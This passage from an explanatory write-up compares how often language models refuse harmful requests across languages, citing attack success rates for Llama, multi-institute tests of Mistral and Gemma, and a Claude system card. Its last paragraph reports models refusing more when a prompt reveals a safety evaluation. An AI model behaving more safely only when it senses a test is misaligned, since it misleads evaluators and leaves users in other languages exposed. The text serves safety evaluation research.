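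Hindi is a counterexample to the idea that SOV order alone weakens refusal. Llama's ASR was 15% in Hindi, which has that order and much less text than Japanese. But Meta lists Hindi as a language Llama 3.1 supports and may have trained the model to refuse in it.

### How large the gaps are now

The gap can still be nearly as large as possible for small open models, as it is for Llama-3.1-8B in Yoruba. Larger models have smaller gaps. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, January 2026), a network of government AI institutes jointly tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B in ten languages and reported that every language was within about 10–15% of English for both models. Human annotators, rather than an automated judge, rated each answer as acceptable or not.

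The results were slightly worse outside English even in languages with plenty of text, such as Mandarin and Japanese. That is consistent with an effect of distance, but it could also be because models get the most safety training in English. The other languages were Cantonese, Farsi, French, Korean, Malay, Swahili and Telugu. Only French is both close to English and rich in text, so the test can't separate the two explanations. Answers also had to be relevant to count as acceptable, and Vij and colleagues found more invented or meaningless text in Farsi, Telugu and Swahili. Part of the gap in those languages may reflect poor language ability rather than weaker refusal. Most of the results come from a single run.

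For the strongest models, the differences seem to be smaller still. *Section 8*, an online summary of the appendix to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that 97.84% of responses to harmful requests were harmless overall, with minimal differences across the seven languages tested. This is weak evidence about untested languages such as Zulu or Guaraní.

The gap can also depend on whether the prompt reveals that the model is being tested. In Garg and colleagues' experiment, the four models refused 77.8% of harmful requests in English and an average of 75.0% in the Indian languages when the introduction gave no hint of a test. When the introduction identified the conversation as a formal safety evaluation, the rates rose to 88.3% and 89.4%, and the gap disappeared. A developer who measures refusal with obvious test questions could therefore find no gap in languages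 where users would still encounter one.
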